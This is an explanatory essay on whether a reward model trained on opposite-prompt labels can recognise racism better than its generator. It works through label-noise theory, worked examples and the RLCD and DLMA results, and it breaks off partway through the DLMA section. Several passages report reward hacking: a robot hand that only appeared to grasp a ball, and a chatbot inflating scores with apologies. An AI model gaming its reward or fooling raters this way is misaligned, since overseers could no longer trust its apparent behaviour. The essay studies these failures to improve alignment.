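# Can a preference model learn to recognise racism better than the generator that produced its training data?

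## What does it mean to recognise racism better than the generator?

A preference model is a neural network that reads a message and a reply to it and scores the reply with a single number. Developers train it on pairs of replies, one of which is labelled as better, and adjust the network until that reply tends to get the higher score. They then use the scores to pick the best of several candidate replies, or as the reward when they train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, which is why many papers call the preference model a reward model. The labels originally came from people, but a language model can supply them instead, and it can write the replies as well. The language model that writes the replies is called the generator.

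The generator receives each message with two opposite prompts, one instructing it to answer without racism and the other instructing it to answer in a racist way. The reply to the non-racist prompt goes into the training data as preferred and the reply to the racist prompt as rejected, without anyone reading either first. These prompt labels record what the generator was told to do, which may differ from what it wrote. It may refuse the racist prompt or answer it harmlessly, and it may still repeat a stereotype when given the non-racist prompt. The question is whether a preference model trained on these labels can distinguish racist replies from non-racist ones more accurately than the labels do, or than the generator itself can.

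Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, gave the procedure this form for harmlessness in general. They inserted a short description, such as "harmless response" or "harmful response", just before the point where the generator begins to write. They wanted the two prompts to make the replies differ in the chosen quality, and to be otherwise as alike as possible so that the replies do not differ in unrelated ways. The second condition is easy to break. One prompt in *ToxiLab* (2024), which generates single texts rather than pairs, asks for hateful content and includes race among the characteristics in its definition of hate, while the opposite prompt asks for text unrelated to hate. A model trained to separate such texts could do well by detecting the subject, and would then give a low score to a reply that condemns racism. The preference model must also see only the message and the reply,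 since the instruction would reveal the label.

Researchers began using generated labels to save human work. Training a chatbot on human feedback typically took tens of thousands of human judgements, and a new objective meant collecting new ones. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judgements of harmlessness with those of a language model. They showed it a conversation, a written principle and two replies marked (A) and (B), asked it to choose one, and used the probabilities it gave the two letters as the label. Their preference model learned from 182,831 such comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Racism was one of several named harms. Yang and colleagues dropped this judge. They argued that two replies to the same prompt are often so similar that the judge's choice between them is largely noise, whereas replies to opposite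 prompts usually differ enough to be labelled by the prompt that produced them.

### From scores to preferences

The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of replies a and b. The formula subtracts one score from the other and converts the difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, because only the difference matters. A preference model therefore ranks replies without drawing any line between racist and acceptable ones, and the score of a single reply means little by itself. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022)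 checked the formula against human choices. The predicted probabilities were very close to the observed frequencies for a model trained on helpfulness alone, but slightly too close to 50% for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty on each labelled pair. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, write this penalty as log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labelled choice. If the model scores the preferred reply three points higher, the penalty is about 0.05. If it scores the other reply three points higher, the penalty is about 3.05, and the next adjustment raises the preferred reply's score and lowers the other's. This objective is still in ordinary use. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value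 Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, train reward models with it on a mixture of human and machine-made labels. "Good" and "bad" in the formula refer only to how the replies are labelled, so training on a mislabelled pair raises the racist reply's score.

### How often the prompt labels are right

A generator might write something racist in 20% of its replies to the non-racist prompt and 70% of its replies to the racist prompt. If the two replies in a pair fail independently, there are four kinds of pair.

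| Reply to the non-racist prompt | Reply to the racist prompt | Share of pairs | Prompt label |
|---|---|---|---|
| not racist | racist | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | correct |
| racist | not racist | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | wrong |
| not racist | not racist | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | no correct order |
| racist | racist | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | no correct order |

Only 62% of the pairs are decided pairs, in which one reply is racist and the other is not. The labels are right in 90.3% of these (56 of 62). That is perhaps surprisingly good for a generator that fails to follow its prompts so often, but a label is wrong only when the generator fails on both replies. If it fails on only one, either both replies are racist or neither is, so the pair has no correct order based on the presence of racism, though one racist reply may be worse than another. The preference model still trains on these undecided pairs, which make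 up the other 38%. Their labels always favour the reply to the non-racist prompt, so the model learns from them whatever else distinguishes the two sets of replies, perhaps tone or length.

Independence is a simplifying assumption, because some messages draw racist replies more often than others. Suppose half the messages are hard, with racist replies 40% and 90% of the time under the two prompts, and half are easy, with 0% and 50%. The averages are still 20% and 70%, but now 52% of pairs carry a correct label and 2% a wrong one, and accuracy on decided pairs rises to 96.3%. Correct labels exceed wrong ones by 50 percentage points in both versions, because that surplus always equals the gap between the two rates. When the replies to a message tend to be racist together, correct and wrong labels therefore fall by the same number of percentage points, which removes a larger share of the wrong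 labels and raises accuracy.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) measured how often generated text matched its prompt for a related problem, toxicity. It used GPT-3 to write 274,186 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups, which included women and disabled people as well as racial and ethnic minorities. Each prompt contained example sentences of the intended kind. Human annotators then judged a sample of statements from 62 toxic and 63 benign prompts. Under ordinary sampling, 95.2% of the statements from benign prompts were benign and 67.7% of those from toxic prompts were toxic. Suppose each statement from a toxic prompt were paired at random with one from a benign prompt and labelled the more toxic of the two. The label would be right for about 97.7% of pairs with one toxic and one benign statement, while 34% of all pairs would contain two statements of the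 same kind and so have no correct order. When the sampling method steered the text towards fooling a toxicity classifier, the match rates fell to 92.1% for benign prompts and 40.3% for toxic ones. The labels would then be right for 88.7% of pairs that had a correct order, and 58% of all pairs would have none. These pair calculations treat every statement that didn't match its prompt as the opposite kind, though annotators could also call a statement ambiguous.

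The figures would probably be different again for a generator with thorough safety training. If it wrote racist text for only 10% of racist prompts and 2% of non-racist ones, 88% of the pairs would be undecided and the labels would be right on 84.5% of the rest. So the standard that the preference model has to beat depends heavily on the generator, and it is not necessarily high when the generator rarely writes racist text.

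### Three claims

"Better than the generator" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

Claim (a) is that the preference model ranks new pairs more accurately than prompt labels do. Testing it requires new pairs from the same opposite prompts, and reference labels from independent judges (usually human) of which replies are racist. In the 20%/70% example, out of 1,000 pairs, 560 have a correct prompt label and 60 a wrong one, so the prompt labels are right on 90.3% of the 620 decided pairs. A preference model that ranks 540 of the 560 correctly, and also 40 of the 60, gets 580 out of 620 right, or 93.5%, which makes it more accurate than the labels. Training could produce such a model if the labelling mistakes follow no pattern that it can learn. Scoring the model against the prompt labels would not reveal this improvement, because it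 agrees with them on 560 of the 620 decided pairs, as would a model that made no mistakes.

Bai and colleagues found something close to claim (a) with human labels. They trained preference models for a helpful and harmless assistant on crowdworkers' choices, then compared the models' choices with those of their company's own researchers on about 320 test pairs. The largest model agreed with the researchers only slightly more than the crowdworkers did, but that still put it nearer to an independent standard than the people who had labelled its data. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was a poor one, and the pairs were about helpfulness and harm in general rather than racism.

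Claim (b) compares the preference model with the generator as a judge. Testing it means asking the generator which of two replies is less racist and comparing its answers with the preference model's ranking. We can't infer from the 90.3% how well the generator would do. It might write a racist reply one time in five yet recognise nearly all of them once it can read the whole text, or it might be worse at judging replies than at writing them. Yang and colleagues concluded that a model with 7 billion parameters was better at writing contrasting replies than at grading them, though the gap largely closed with 30 billion. A preference model could therefore be more accurate than the prompt labels but less accurate than the generator's own judgement, in which case it would make sense to have the generator label the pairs.

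Whether the preference model beats the generator also depends on how the generator is questioned. *Constitutional AI* found that larger language models chose the better reply markedly more often when they first wrote out their reasoning. Beating the generator's one-letter answers is therefore a weak test, and claim (b) is interesting only if the generator is questioned by the best method available. Agreement with people is also not quite the same as accuracy. In the helpful-and-harmless study, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of pairs, so a judge that departs from one group's labels is not necessarily wrong. Because people disagree about what is racist, the reference labels need several annotators and some record of where they disagree.

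Claim (c) concerns use. Give the generator the non-racist prompt, draw several replies, and keep the one with the highest score. If the preference model ranks correctly among these replies, the ones that survive will contain less racism than the generator produces at its best, which in the example is 20%. With two independent draws, both replies are racist 4% of the time and exactly one is racist 32% of the time. Let q be the share of those mixed cases in which the preference model puts the non-racist reply on top. The racist share of the chosen replies is then

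0.04 + 0.32 × (1 − q)

A perfect ranking of two replies reduces the share of racist replies from 20% to 4%, and a ranking with q = 0.9 reduces it to 7.2%. At q = 0.5 the choice is random and the share stays at 20%. Below that, selection increases the share. If racism clusters on hard messages, as in the earlier example, even a perfect ranking only reduces the share to 8%, because both replies to the same message are more often racist.

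The accuracy measured for claim (a) can't be used as an estimate of q. Replies to opposite prompts may differ in style as well as in racism, and a model that had learned only to recognise which prompt produced a reply would match the labels exactly, getting 90.3% of decided pairs right. If both replies came from the non-racist prompt, the same model would have to guess. These comparisons are probably harder in any case. When Bai and colleagues restricted their test to pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave several reasons: the distinctions are finer, the training data contain few replies of that quality, and two good replies naturally get similar scores. For racism, the model would have to tell a faint insinuation from an innocent remark after training mostly on pairs with cruder differences.

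Searches of the preprint literature found no study that tests all three claims on racism alone against independent labels. *Machines Do See Color* (2024) isolates racism and separates covert from overt forms, but it classifies tweets from Ecuador and involves no generated pairs. Only one of the sixteen prompt pairs that Yang and colleagues used for harmlessness names racism, in a phrase that also covers sexism and social bias. *ToxiGen* comes closest. Hartvigsen and colleagues trained two existing toxicity classifiers on prompt labels, and both became better at ranking human-labelled text. On the human-checked part of the new dataset, the chance that the classifier HateBERT scored a random toxic statement above a random benign one rose from 57% to 96%. However, they compared the classifiers with their own earlier versions, and did not report how the prompt labels would have ranked the same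 statements or how GPT-3 would have done as a judge.

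## How can a model become more accurate than its training labels?

A preference model fits all its training pairs with one set of parameters, so what it learns from one pair changes its scores for similar replies in other pairs. Suppose twenty training pairs each contain roughly the same racist joke and polite answer, and two of the pairs are mislabelled. Training on those two raises the joke's score, but training on the other eighteen lowers it more, so the joke ends up scoring below the polite answer in all twenty pairs, including the mislabelled ones.

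The less accurate the labels are, the more similar pairs this takes. At the 90.3% accuracy of the earlier example, a single label is wrong 9.7% of the time, the majority of three labels is wrong 2.6% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.8% of the time. At 60% accuracy, the majority of five is wrong 32% of the time, but the majority of 101 is wrong about 2% of the time.

These figures assume that errors are random and unrelated to what a reply says. Systematic errors instead recur on a recognisable kind of reply. If most of the twenty labels had favoured the joke, the model would have learned to favour it too, and more data of the same kind would have increased the joke's lead.

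### When wrong labels cancel out

A short calculation makes the case of random errors exact. Let p be the probability that a correct label would prefer reply x to reply y, and suppose that every label flips with the same probability f. The label in the training data then prefers x with probability

(1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½)

If f is below one half, the factor 1 − 2f is positive, so the win rate after flipping is closer to 50% than p but stays on the same side. Flipping therefore weakens every preference without reversing any, and the best ranking stays the same. With 9.7% of labels flipped, a reply that should always win does so 90.3% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a lead of 2.23 points. A model that learned this lead would rank every such pair correctly.

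Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed this model of labelling mistakes in 1988. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allowed positive and negative labels to flip at different rates. If η is the probability that an example's correct label is positive, the observed label is positive with probability

(1 − f₊ − f₋)η + f₋

where f₊ is the rate at which positive labels flip and f₋ the rate for negative ones. As long as the two rates add up to less than 1, this probability rises with η. A classifier trained on the flipped labels may put its cut-off in the wrong place, but it can still put the examples in the right order, and order is all that a preference model needs. The earlier example has unequal rates of this sort. If the generator writes equal numbers of replies to the two prompts, 27% of the non-racist replies come from the racist prompt and 22% of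 the racist replies come from the non-racist prompt. The total is 49.5%, well under the limit.

Natarajan and colleagues also flipped labels deliberately and tested the trained classifiers against the original labels. On a standard two-dimensional dataset, a classifier with no correction for noise was 90.8% accurate after training on clean labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, it was still 88.5% accurate, although only 60% of its training labels were correct. Results were worse on small datasets. On a heart-disease dataset with 270 examples, one of their noise-correcting methods fell from 83% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped to 57% with 40% flipped, barely better than always guessing the more common class.

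Experiments with images used a much higher proportion of wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took pictures of handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled pictures for every correctly labelled one. At that ratio only about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with about 10 for pure guessing, yet a neural network still identified 91% of the test digits. The researchers suggested that adjustments from random labels roughly cancel when averaged over a batch of examples, while those from correct labels add up. The network needed more correctly labelled data as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits when each came with ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

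These proportions do not apply directly to preference pairs. With ten digits, the correct label can be the most common one even if only 11% of labels are correct. A preference label has only two possible values, so more than half of the labels have to be correct. Adding 100 random labels to each correct one would leave 50.5% of preference labels correct.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested mistakes with a pattern, where each digit was mislabelled as some digits more often than as others. The network did about as well as with random mistakes until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the correct one, and then its accuracy dropped sharply. However, the mistakes depended only on which digit a picture showed, not on the handwriting, whereas a generator may well fail more often on some kinds of racism than on others.

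### When they do not

Later theory has confirmed the favourable result for random errors under certain conditions. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as their training data grows, provided that the errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels and, with two classes, affect fewer than half the examples. The paper has no comparable proof for other kinds of error.

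Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, let the chance of a mistake vary from one example to the next. For two classes, they measured how much information the noisy labels carry about an example by dividing the distance of the noisy label's probability from 50% by the distance of the correct label's probability from 50%. The measure is zero if the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of 50%. For a pair with a definite correct order, it is 0.81 when the labels are right 90.3% of the time and 0.2 when they are right 60% of the time. In the bounds they derived, the error due to limited data is inversely proportional to this measure and to the square root of the number of examples, so the less accurate labels would need about sixteen times as many pairs for the same guarantee.

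More data cannot help where the measure is zero, because the label there is wrong more often than right, or at least points to the less likely answer. A model that fits the labels well will learn the wrong answer. If such examples make up a share ε of the total, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an error rate closer than ε/2 to the best possible without further assumptions. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, found a similar limit, with a minimum worst-case error proportional to the level of noise. Zhu and colleagues showed that when every example has a definite answer, noise leaves the best classifier unchanged only if the correct label is the most probable one for every example. For preference pairs, this means that the labels must be right more than half the time on every kind of pair, which a high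 average accuracy doesn't ensure.

Real human mistakes can come close to meeting the condition. Three people labelled each photograph in one collection, and its hardest version uses a wrong label wherever any of the three gave one, which makes 40.21% of its labels wrong. Zhu and colleagues used these labels to train a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a network already trained on images without labels. The classifier was 95.71% accurate. They conjectured that a wrong label was more likely than the right one on at most 4% of the images. When they instead trained a whole network on noisy labels, it overfitted, learning the mistakes in its training examples as well as the pattern behind them. Errors therefore don't automatically cancel out in a network large enough to memorise individual labels.

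### What training on opposite prompts aims at

Prompt labels are not correct labels with a few flipped at random, and a model trained to predict them learns to guess which prompt produced each reply. Take one message and two replies to it, x and y, one from each prompt. Let N(x) be the probability that the generator writes x when given the non-racist prompt, and R(x) the probability that it writes x when given the racist prompt. There are two ways in which this pair could have arisen. If x came from the non-racist prompt and y from the racist one, the probability is N(x)R(y), and the label prefers x. The other way round it is N(y)R(x), and the label prefers y. Among all appearances of the pair, the label therefore prefers x with probability

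N(x)R(y) / [N(x)R(y) + N(y)R(x)]

Dividing the top and bottom by N(x)R(y) turns this into

σ( [log N(x) − log R(x)] − [log N(y) − log R(y)] )

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score

r(x) = log P(x | non-racist prompt) − log P(x | racist prompt)

The training penalty is lowest, on average, when the predicted probabilities equal the actual frequencies. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit those frequencies would learn to score each reply by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is the reply's probability under the non-racist prompt divided by its probability under the racist one. A reply that is four times as probable under the non-racist prompt would score log 4, or about 1.39. The model might also add a constant to all the scores for a given message, but this would not change how the replies rank.

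The formula gives a reply a high score when the generator is more likely to write it under one prompt than under the other. The reply's subject, tone or length could cause that difference just as well as its lack of racism, because the formula has no term for racism itself. So the model can detect racism only as well as racism explains the difference in likelihood.

### Two generators with the same label accuracy

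Generator A's two prompts change only how often its replies are racist. As in the earlier example, 20% of its replies to the non-racist prompt are racist, compared with 70% of its replies to the racist prompt. Every non-racist reply therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, and every racist reply has a ratio of 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. Pairs in which both replies are racist, or neither is, don't affect the ideal scores, because their labels are equally likely to favour either reply. In every decided pair the non-racist reply has the higher ratio, so the preference model ranks 100% of decided pairs correctly after training on labels that were right for 90.3% of them.

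Generator B writes racist replies equally often, but its prompts also change how often it mentions race. Some of its non-racist replies discuss race harmlessly, for instance by explaining a civil rights law, and others do not mention it.

| Kind of reply | Under the non-racist prompt | Under the racist prompt | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| racist | 20% | 70% | 0.29 |
| harmless discussion of race | 5% | 25% | 0.2 |
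| no mention of race | 75% | 5% | 15 |

The prompt labels are again right on 90.3% of decided pairs. But under the racist prompt, generator B discusses race harmlessly five times as often as under the non-racist one, and writes racist replies only 3.5 times as often. The ideal preference model therefore ranks harmless discussion of race below racist replies.

The decided pairs are of two kinds. In 53.5% of all pairs, a racist reply is paired with one that does not mention race. The labels are right on 98.1% of these, and the model is right on all of them. In another 8.5%, a racist reply is paired with harmless discussion of race. The labels are right on only 41.2% of these, and the model is right on none. The model therefore removes the labels' errors where they are rare but gets every pair wrong where most labels are wrong. Its overall accuracy is 53.5 out of 62, or 86.3%, which is lower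 than that of the labels it learned from.

A small change in the generator would reverse the result. If generator B discussed race harmlessly in 8% of its replies to the non-racist prompt and left it unmentioned in 72%, the ratio for harmless discussion would rise to 0.32, just above the 0.29 for racism. The ideal model would then rank every decided pair correctly. The labels would still be 90.3% accurate, so nobody could tell the two versions of the generator apart by label accuracy. But the labels would now be right on 52.8% of the pairs that compare harmless discussion with racism, and a model would need a great many pairs to detect such a small majority.

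When developers use the original model to choose between two replies to the non-racist prompt, the share of racist replies falls from 20% to 6%. This is close to the 4% that a perfect ranking achieves, because most racist replies are paired with ones that don't mention race. Harmless discussion of race falls from 5% to 0.25%, since the model chooses such a reply only when both replies are of that kind. Counting only the racist replies would make the model look successful, even though it also removed nearly all the legitimate discussion of race.

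### Where an advantage over the generator could come from

Developers can calculate the likelihood ratio from the generator's own probabilities. They run the generator on a finished reply after each of the two prompts, add up the log probabilities of the reply's words, and subtract one total from the other. A method called DLMA scores pairs this way. An ideal preference model trained on unlimited data would give the same ranking, so a preference model can be more accurate than this calculation only if it departs from the ideal. It might do so because its data are limited, because it favours simple rules, or because it draws on knowledge from outside those data. Asking the generator directly whether a reply is racist might also give more or less accurate judgements than the calculation.

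Limited data can help because the generator's ratio depends on every detail of a reply. Its logarithm is a sum of many small terms, one for each word or part of a word, and most of them may have nothing to do with racism. Suppose generator A's wording also differs slightly between its prompts, in ways unrelated to racism. When one of two replies to the non-racist prompt is racist, the other still leads by 2.23 points for its content. If the points due to wording follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2, they outweigh that lead in about 13% of comparisons between a racist and a non-racist reply. A preference model with a modest number of training pairs could not learn thousands of slight differences in wording. If it learned only the large, recurring difference in racist content, it would get all these comparisons right.

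A preference for simple rules can also help, but only if the simple rule is good. For generator B, we can calculate the average training penalty of models that distinguish fewer kinds of reply than the ideal model does. The last column assumes that a model guesses when it gives both replies the same score.

| What the model distinguishes | Average penalty | Decided pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
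| nothing | 0.693 | 50% |
| racist or not | 0.461 | 100% |
| race mentioned or not | 0.254 | 93.1% |
| all three kinds of reply | 0.252 | 86.3% |

The rule that a developer wants separates racist replies from all others, but it fits the prompt labels much less well than a rule that only detects mentions of race, so training would strongly favour the second rule. Even so, a model that had learned only to detect mentions of race would be right on 93.1% of decided pairs, which is better than both the labels and the ideal model. Learning the rest of the likelihood ratio would lower the penalty by only 0.002 and reduce accuracy by almost seven percentage points. A developer who had fewer pairs or stopped training early might therefore end up with the more accurate model. That would be luck, however, and the model could not tell a racist remark from a history lesson that mentions race.

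A preference model usually starts out as a language model that has already learned from a great deal of text, and this knowledge can help it learn from noisy labels. In the experiment with mislabelled photographs, Zhu and colleagues used a linear classifier, which can use only the distinctions that its features already make. DINOv2's features had largely separated the categories, so the bad labels were needed only to attach names to them. If a language model's internal features already separate racist from non-racist text, a fairly small number of noisy pairs might be enough to connect that distinction to the score. But the same features probably distinguish at least as clearly between texts that mention race and texts that don't, and with generator B the labels would favour that distinction. Prior knowledge makes a rule easier to learn but doesn't ensure that the labels select the right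 one. It also gives the preference model an advantage over the generator only if the generator lacks that knowledge or the generator's likelihood ratio fails to reflect it.

### Are rating errors random or systematic?

The experiments with noisy labels have become part of a wider argument about whether AI systems trained on imperfect judgements will learn what people meant. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue by Zack M. Davis, presents the disagreement through an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Doomimir argues that human raters make mistakes, so training rewards a system for modelling the rating process instead of adopting the goal behind it. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but cannot reconcile it with the digit experiments, in which networks did well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings should reduce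 performance by more than a little, and the scene ends without an answer.

Readers of the dialogue cited an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be fatal to humanity. In an earlier list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that human raters make regular errors that can be described briefly. A system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly therefore learns the errors too. Suppose the right answer is always 0 but a third of the labels are 1. If those wrong labels are scattered at random, the best prediction is 0 every time, which is always correct. If every third label is 1, a learner can predict where the errors fall, so the best prediction of the labels includes them and is wrong a third of the time.

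The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the experiment with systematically mislabelled digits. One reader pointed out that the correct label remained the most common until the highest error rate, where a wrong label became equally common and accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. On that reading, the experiment supports Yudkowsky, because it suggests that a network will adopt any mistake that becomes the most common label. The other side argued that frequently labelling a 1 as a 7 is already a regular, easily described mistake, and the networks tolerated it at quite high rates, so an error can be systematic without doing much harm. The reply was that the network may well have learned how common the mistake was, but the test could not show this because it counted only the network's most probable answer.

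That last point also applies to preference models. A reply that wins 60% of its labelled comparisons gets the higher score just as surely as one that wins 95%, so a minority of wrong labels doesn't show in the ranking. Simplicia is therefore right about generator A, and Yudkowsky is right about the pairs from generator B that set racism against harmless discussion. Which of them is right depends on whether the labels are mostly wrong on some kind of pair that the model can recognise. An average error rate can't establish this, and neither can a test scored against the same flawed ratings, because it would count a learned mistake as a success.

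Such pairs may also do more harm than their share of the data suggests once developers train a chatbot to produce replies with high scores. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using human judgements of video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The raters' mistake applied to a narrow range of positions, but training moved the hand into that range. Similarly, a kind of racist reply that is rare in the training pairs could become common if the preference model wrongly gave it a high score.

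Refusals are a likely source of majority error in prompt labels. Suppose the safety-trained generator from the earlier example, which writes racist text for 10% of racist prompts and 2% of non-racist ones, also refuses 85% of the racist prompts and 1% of the non-racist ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2 for a racist reply and about 0.01 for a refusal. In pairs of a refusal and a racist reply, the racist reply comes from the non-racist prompt, and so is labelled as the better one, 17 times out of 18. The labels would still be right on 84.5% of all decided pairs, but a preference model that fitted them well would score racist replies above refusals.

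## What happened when the training pairs came from opposite prompts?

Yang and colleagues tested the procedure with generators that had no safety training, so refusals should have caused fewer wrong labels than in the example above. They used two versions of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. Both had been trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. For harmlessness, the researchers started from just over 40,000 conversations, many of them offensive, that stopped where the assistant was due to reply. For each conversation, they picked one of sixteen pairs of opposite descriptions at random and wrote two prompts, each with one of the descriptions in brackets after the assistant's name. For example, one prompt might include "thoughtful response" and the other "thoughtless response". To increase the contrast, they attached the opposite description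 to the assistant's earlier replies.

The researchers labelled each pair of replies according to the prompts that produced them and trained a preference model on the pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot. The preference model scored the chatbot's replies, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The preference model and the chatbot both started as LLaMA 7B, even when LLaMA 30B had written the training pairs.

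Some of the published pairs have good labels and some have bad ones. In one conversation, a user wanted to accuse someone of a serious crime. The 7B generator produced advice against it under the favourable description and encouragement under the unfavourable one, so the label was right. In another, a user asked how to vandalise a gay person's mailbox. The 30B generator produced a reply offering lots of ways to help under the favourable description, and a reply that the request showed the user didn't know right from wrong under the unfavourable one, so the offer of help was wrongly labelled as the better response.

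Only one pair of descriptions, "politically correct response" and "racist, sexist, socially biased response", mentions racism. That pair would have produced about 2,500 of the 40,000 training pairs, so racism was a small part of the preference model's training data.

Early trials also showed that the scores could easily reward the wrong behaviour. When the favourable descriptions mentioned politeness, the chatbot soon learned to raise its score by beginning most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". We would expect this from the likelihood ratio, because an apology is more probable after a request for politeness and so gets a high score whatever follows it. Yang and colleagues removed many of the mentions of politeness.

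### How accurate was the preference model?

Yang and colleagues tested their preference models on 2,000 pairs from Anthropic's earlier work, for which people had chosen the better reply. On harmlessness, the model trained on the 7B generator's pairs agreed with the human choice 52.4% of the time, and the model trained on the 30B generator's pairs did so 55.9% of the time. A model that guessed on 2,000 pairs would score between about 47.8% and 52.2% nineteen times in twenty, so 52.4% is only just distinguishable from guessing. The 55.9% is clearly better than chance, but that model still disagreed with people on 44% of pairs.

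Perfect agreement was impossible because people often disagree with each other about such pairs. But the same method did noticeably better on helpfulness, with 64.4% and 66.7%, so this disagreement is probably not the whole explanation.

The accuracy figures for opposite prompts look better when compared with those for the rival method, in which the generator writes two replies to the same ordinary prompt and then judges which is less harmful. Preference models trained on those judgements were 35.6% accurate on harmlessness with the 7B generator and 45.7% with the 30B one. Yang and colleagues rightly presented this as an advantage for opposite prompts, but the 35.6% is strange. If the judgements had only been noisy, the model's accuracy should have been near 50%. A model that is wrong on 64.4% of pairs has learned something closely related to what people prefer, but in reverse. Reversing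 all its choices would make it more accurate than either model trained on opposite prompts.

Yang and colleagues suggested two causes. A small language model asked "which is less harmful?" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse reply. The judging instructions, taken from *Constitutional AI*, also included helpfulness as a criterion in some cases, and the more helpful answer to a harmful request is often the more harmful one. Either would be a systematic error, which training cannot average away. Adding worked examples to the judging prompt raised the accuracy of the resulting preference models to 40.6% and, with the 30B generator, 57.0%. The second figure is slightly above the 55.9% for opposite prompts, but the difference could be chance.

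### How accurate were the prompt labels?

We can tell whether a preference model has become more accurate than its labels only if we know how accurate the labels are. Yang and colleagues estimated this with a separate preference model instead of human judges. They trained it on Anthropic's human-labelled data and counted how often it agreed with the labels on the generated pairs. Their estimates can be compared with the accuracy of the preference models trained on those labels.

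| Quality | Source of labels | Generator | Labels, checked by a separate model | Trained preference model, checked against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmlessness | opposite prompts | 7B | 54% | 52.4% |
| harmlessness | opposite prompts | 30B | 60% | 55.9% |
| harmlessness | generator as judge | 7B | 44% | 35.6% |
| harmlessness | generator as judge | 30B | 46% | 45.7% |
| helpfulness | opposite prompts | 7B | 68% | 64.4% |
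| helpfulness | opposite prompts | 30B | 74% | 66.7% |
| helpfulness | generator as judge | 7B | 56% | 60.6% |
| helpfulness | generator as judge | 30B | 66% | 66.2% |

In all four rows for opposite prompts, the trained model has a lower figure than its labels. This doesn't refute claim (a), that the preference model ranks new pairs more accurately than prompt labels do, because the two columns measure accuracy on different pairs and against different judges. LLaMA generated the labelled pairs, while the test pairs contain replies from Anthropic's models. A fair test would have scored both the labels and the preference model against human judgments of a new batch of LLaMA's pairs.

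A label accuracy of 54% is also weaker evidence of poor labels than it seems, because the separate model had to choose a winner in every pair, even when both replies were harmless or both harmful. If it split those undecided pairs evenly and judged the rest perfectly, and the labels were right on 90.3% of decided pairs, as in the earlier example, an overall accuracy of 54% would mean that only about 10% of the pairs were decided, and 60% would mean about 25%. Many decided pairs with poor labels could equally produce the same totals. Mistakes by the separate model would also pull the estimate towards 50%, so the true accuracy may have been somewhat higher.

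Preference data produced by other methods also contains inaccurate labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) compared public preference datasets and found estimated error rates from minor to nearly 50%. It also notes that errors in such data typically depend on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

Yang and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect better results even from poor labels. They model harmlessness as a position on a scale. Replies to any one prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge perceives each reply's position with an error of the same typical size. Such a judge correctly labels 75% of pairs drawn from the same prompt, but only 52.8% of those whose positions differ by 0.2 or less. If the averages for the two opposite prompts are 3 apart, labels based on the prompts are right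 for 57.4% of pairs that close, and for about 98% of all pairs.

The measured accuracies of 54% and 60% would put the averages only 0.14 and 0.36 standard deviations apart. Under these simplified assumptions, an ideal preference model would still rank every pair correctly, because the two bell curves have the same width and differ only in their averages, so the likelihood ratio rises steadily with harmlessness. 40,000 pairs would also be enough to detect the tendency, since 54% of them is a majority of 21,600 to 18,400. The trained model's accuracy of 52.4% therefore suggests that at least one assumption failed. Perhaps the prompts changed much besides harmlessness, or what the model learned about LLaMA's replies did not apply to the replies in the test.

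### Scoring replies with the generator's own probabilities

A later experiment supports the second explanation. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced DLMA, the method mentioned earlier that calculates the likelihood ratio directly. Liu, Bai and colleagues used Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and reused descriptions from Yang and colleagues. The score for a pair, R, is the logarithm of the first reply's likelihood ratio minus the logarithm of the second's, so a positive R favours the first reply. In the generated pairs, the reply to the favourable prompt comes first.

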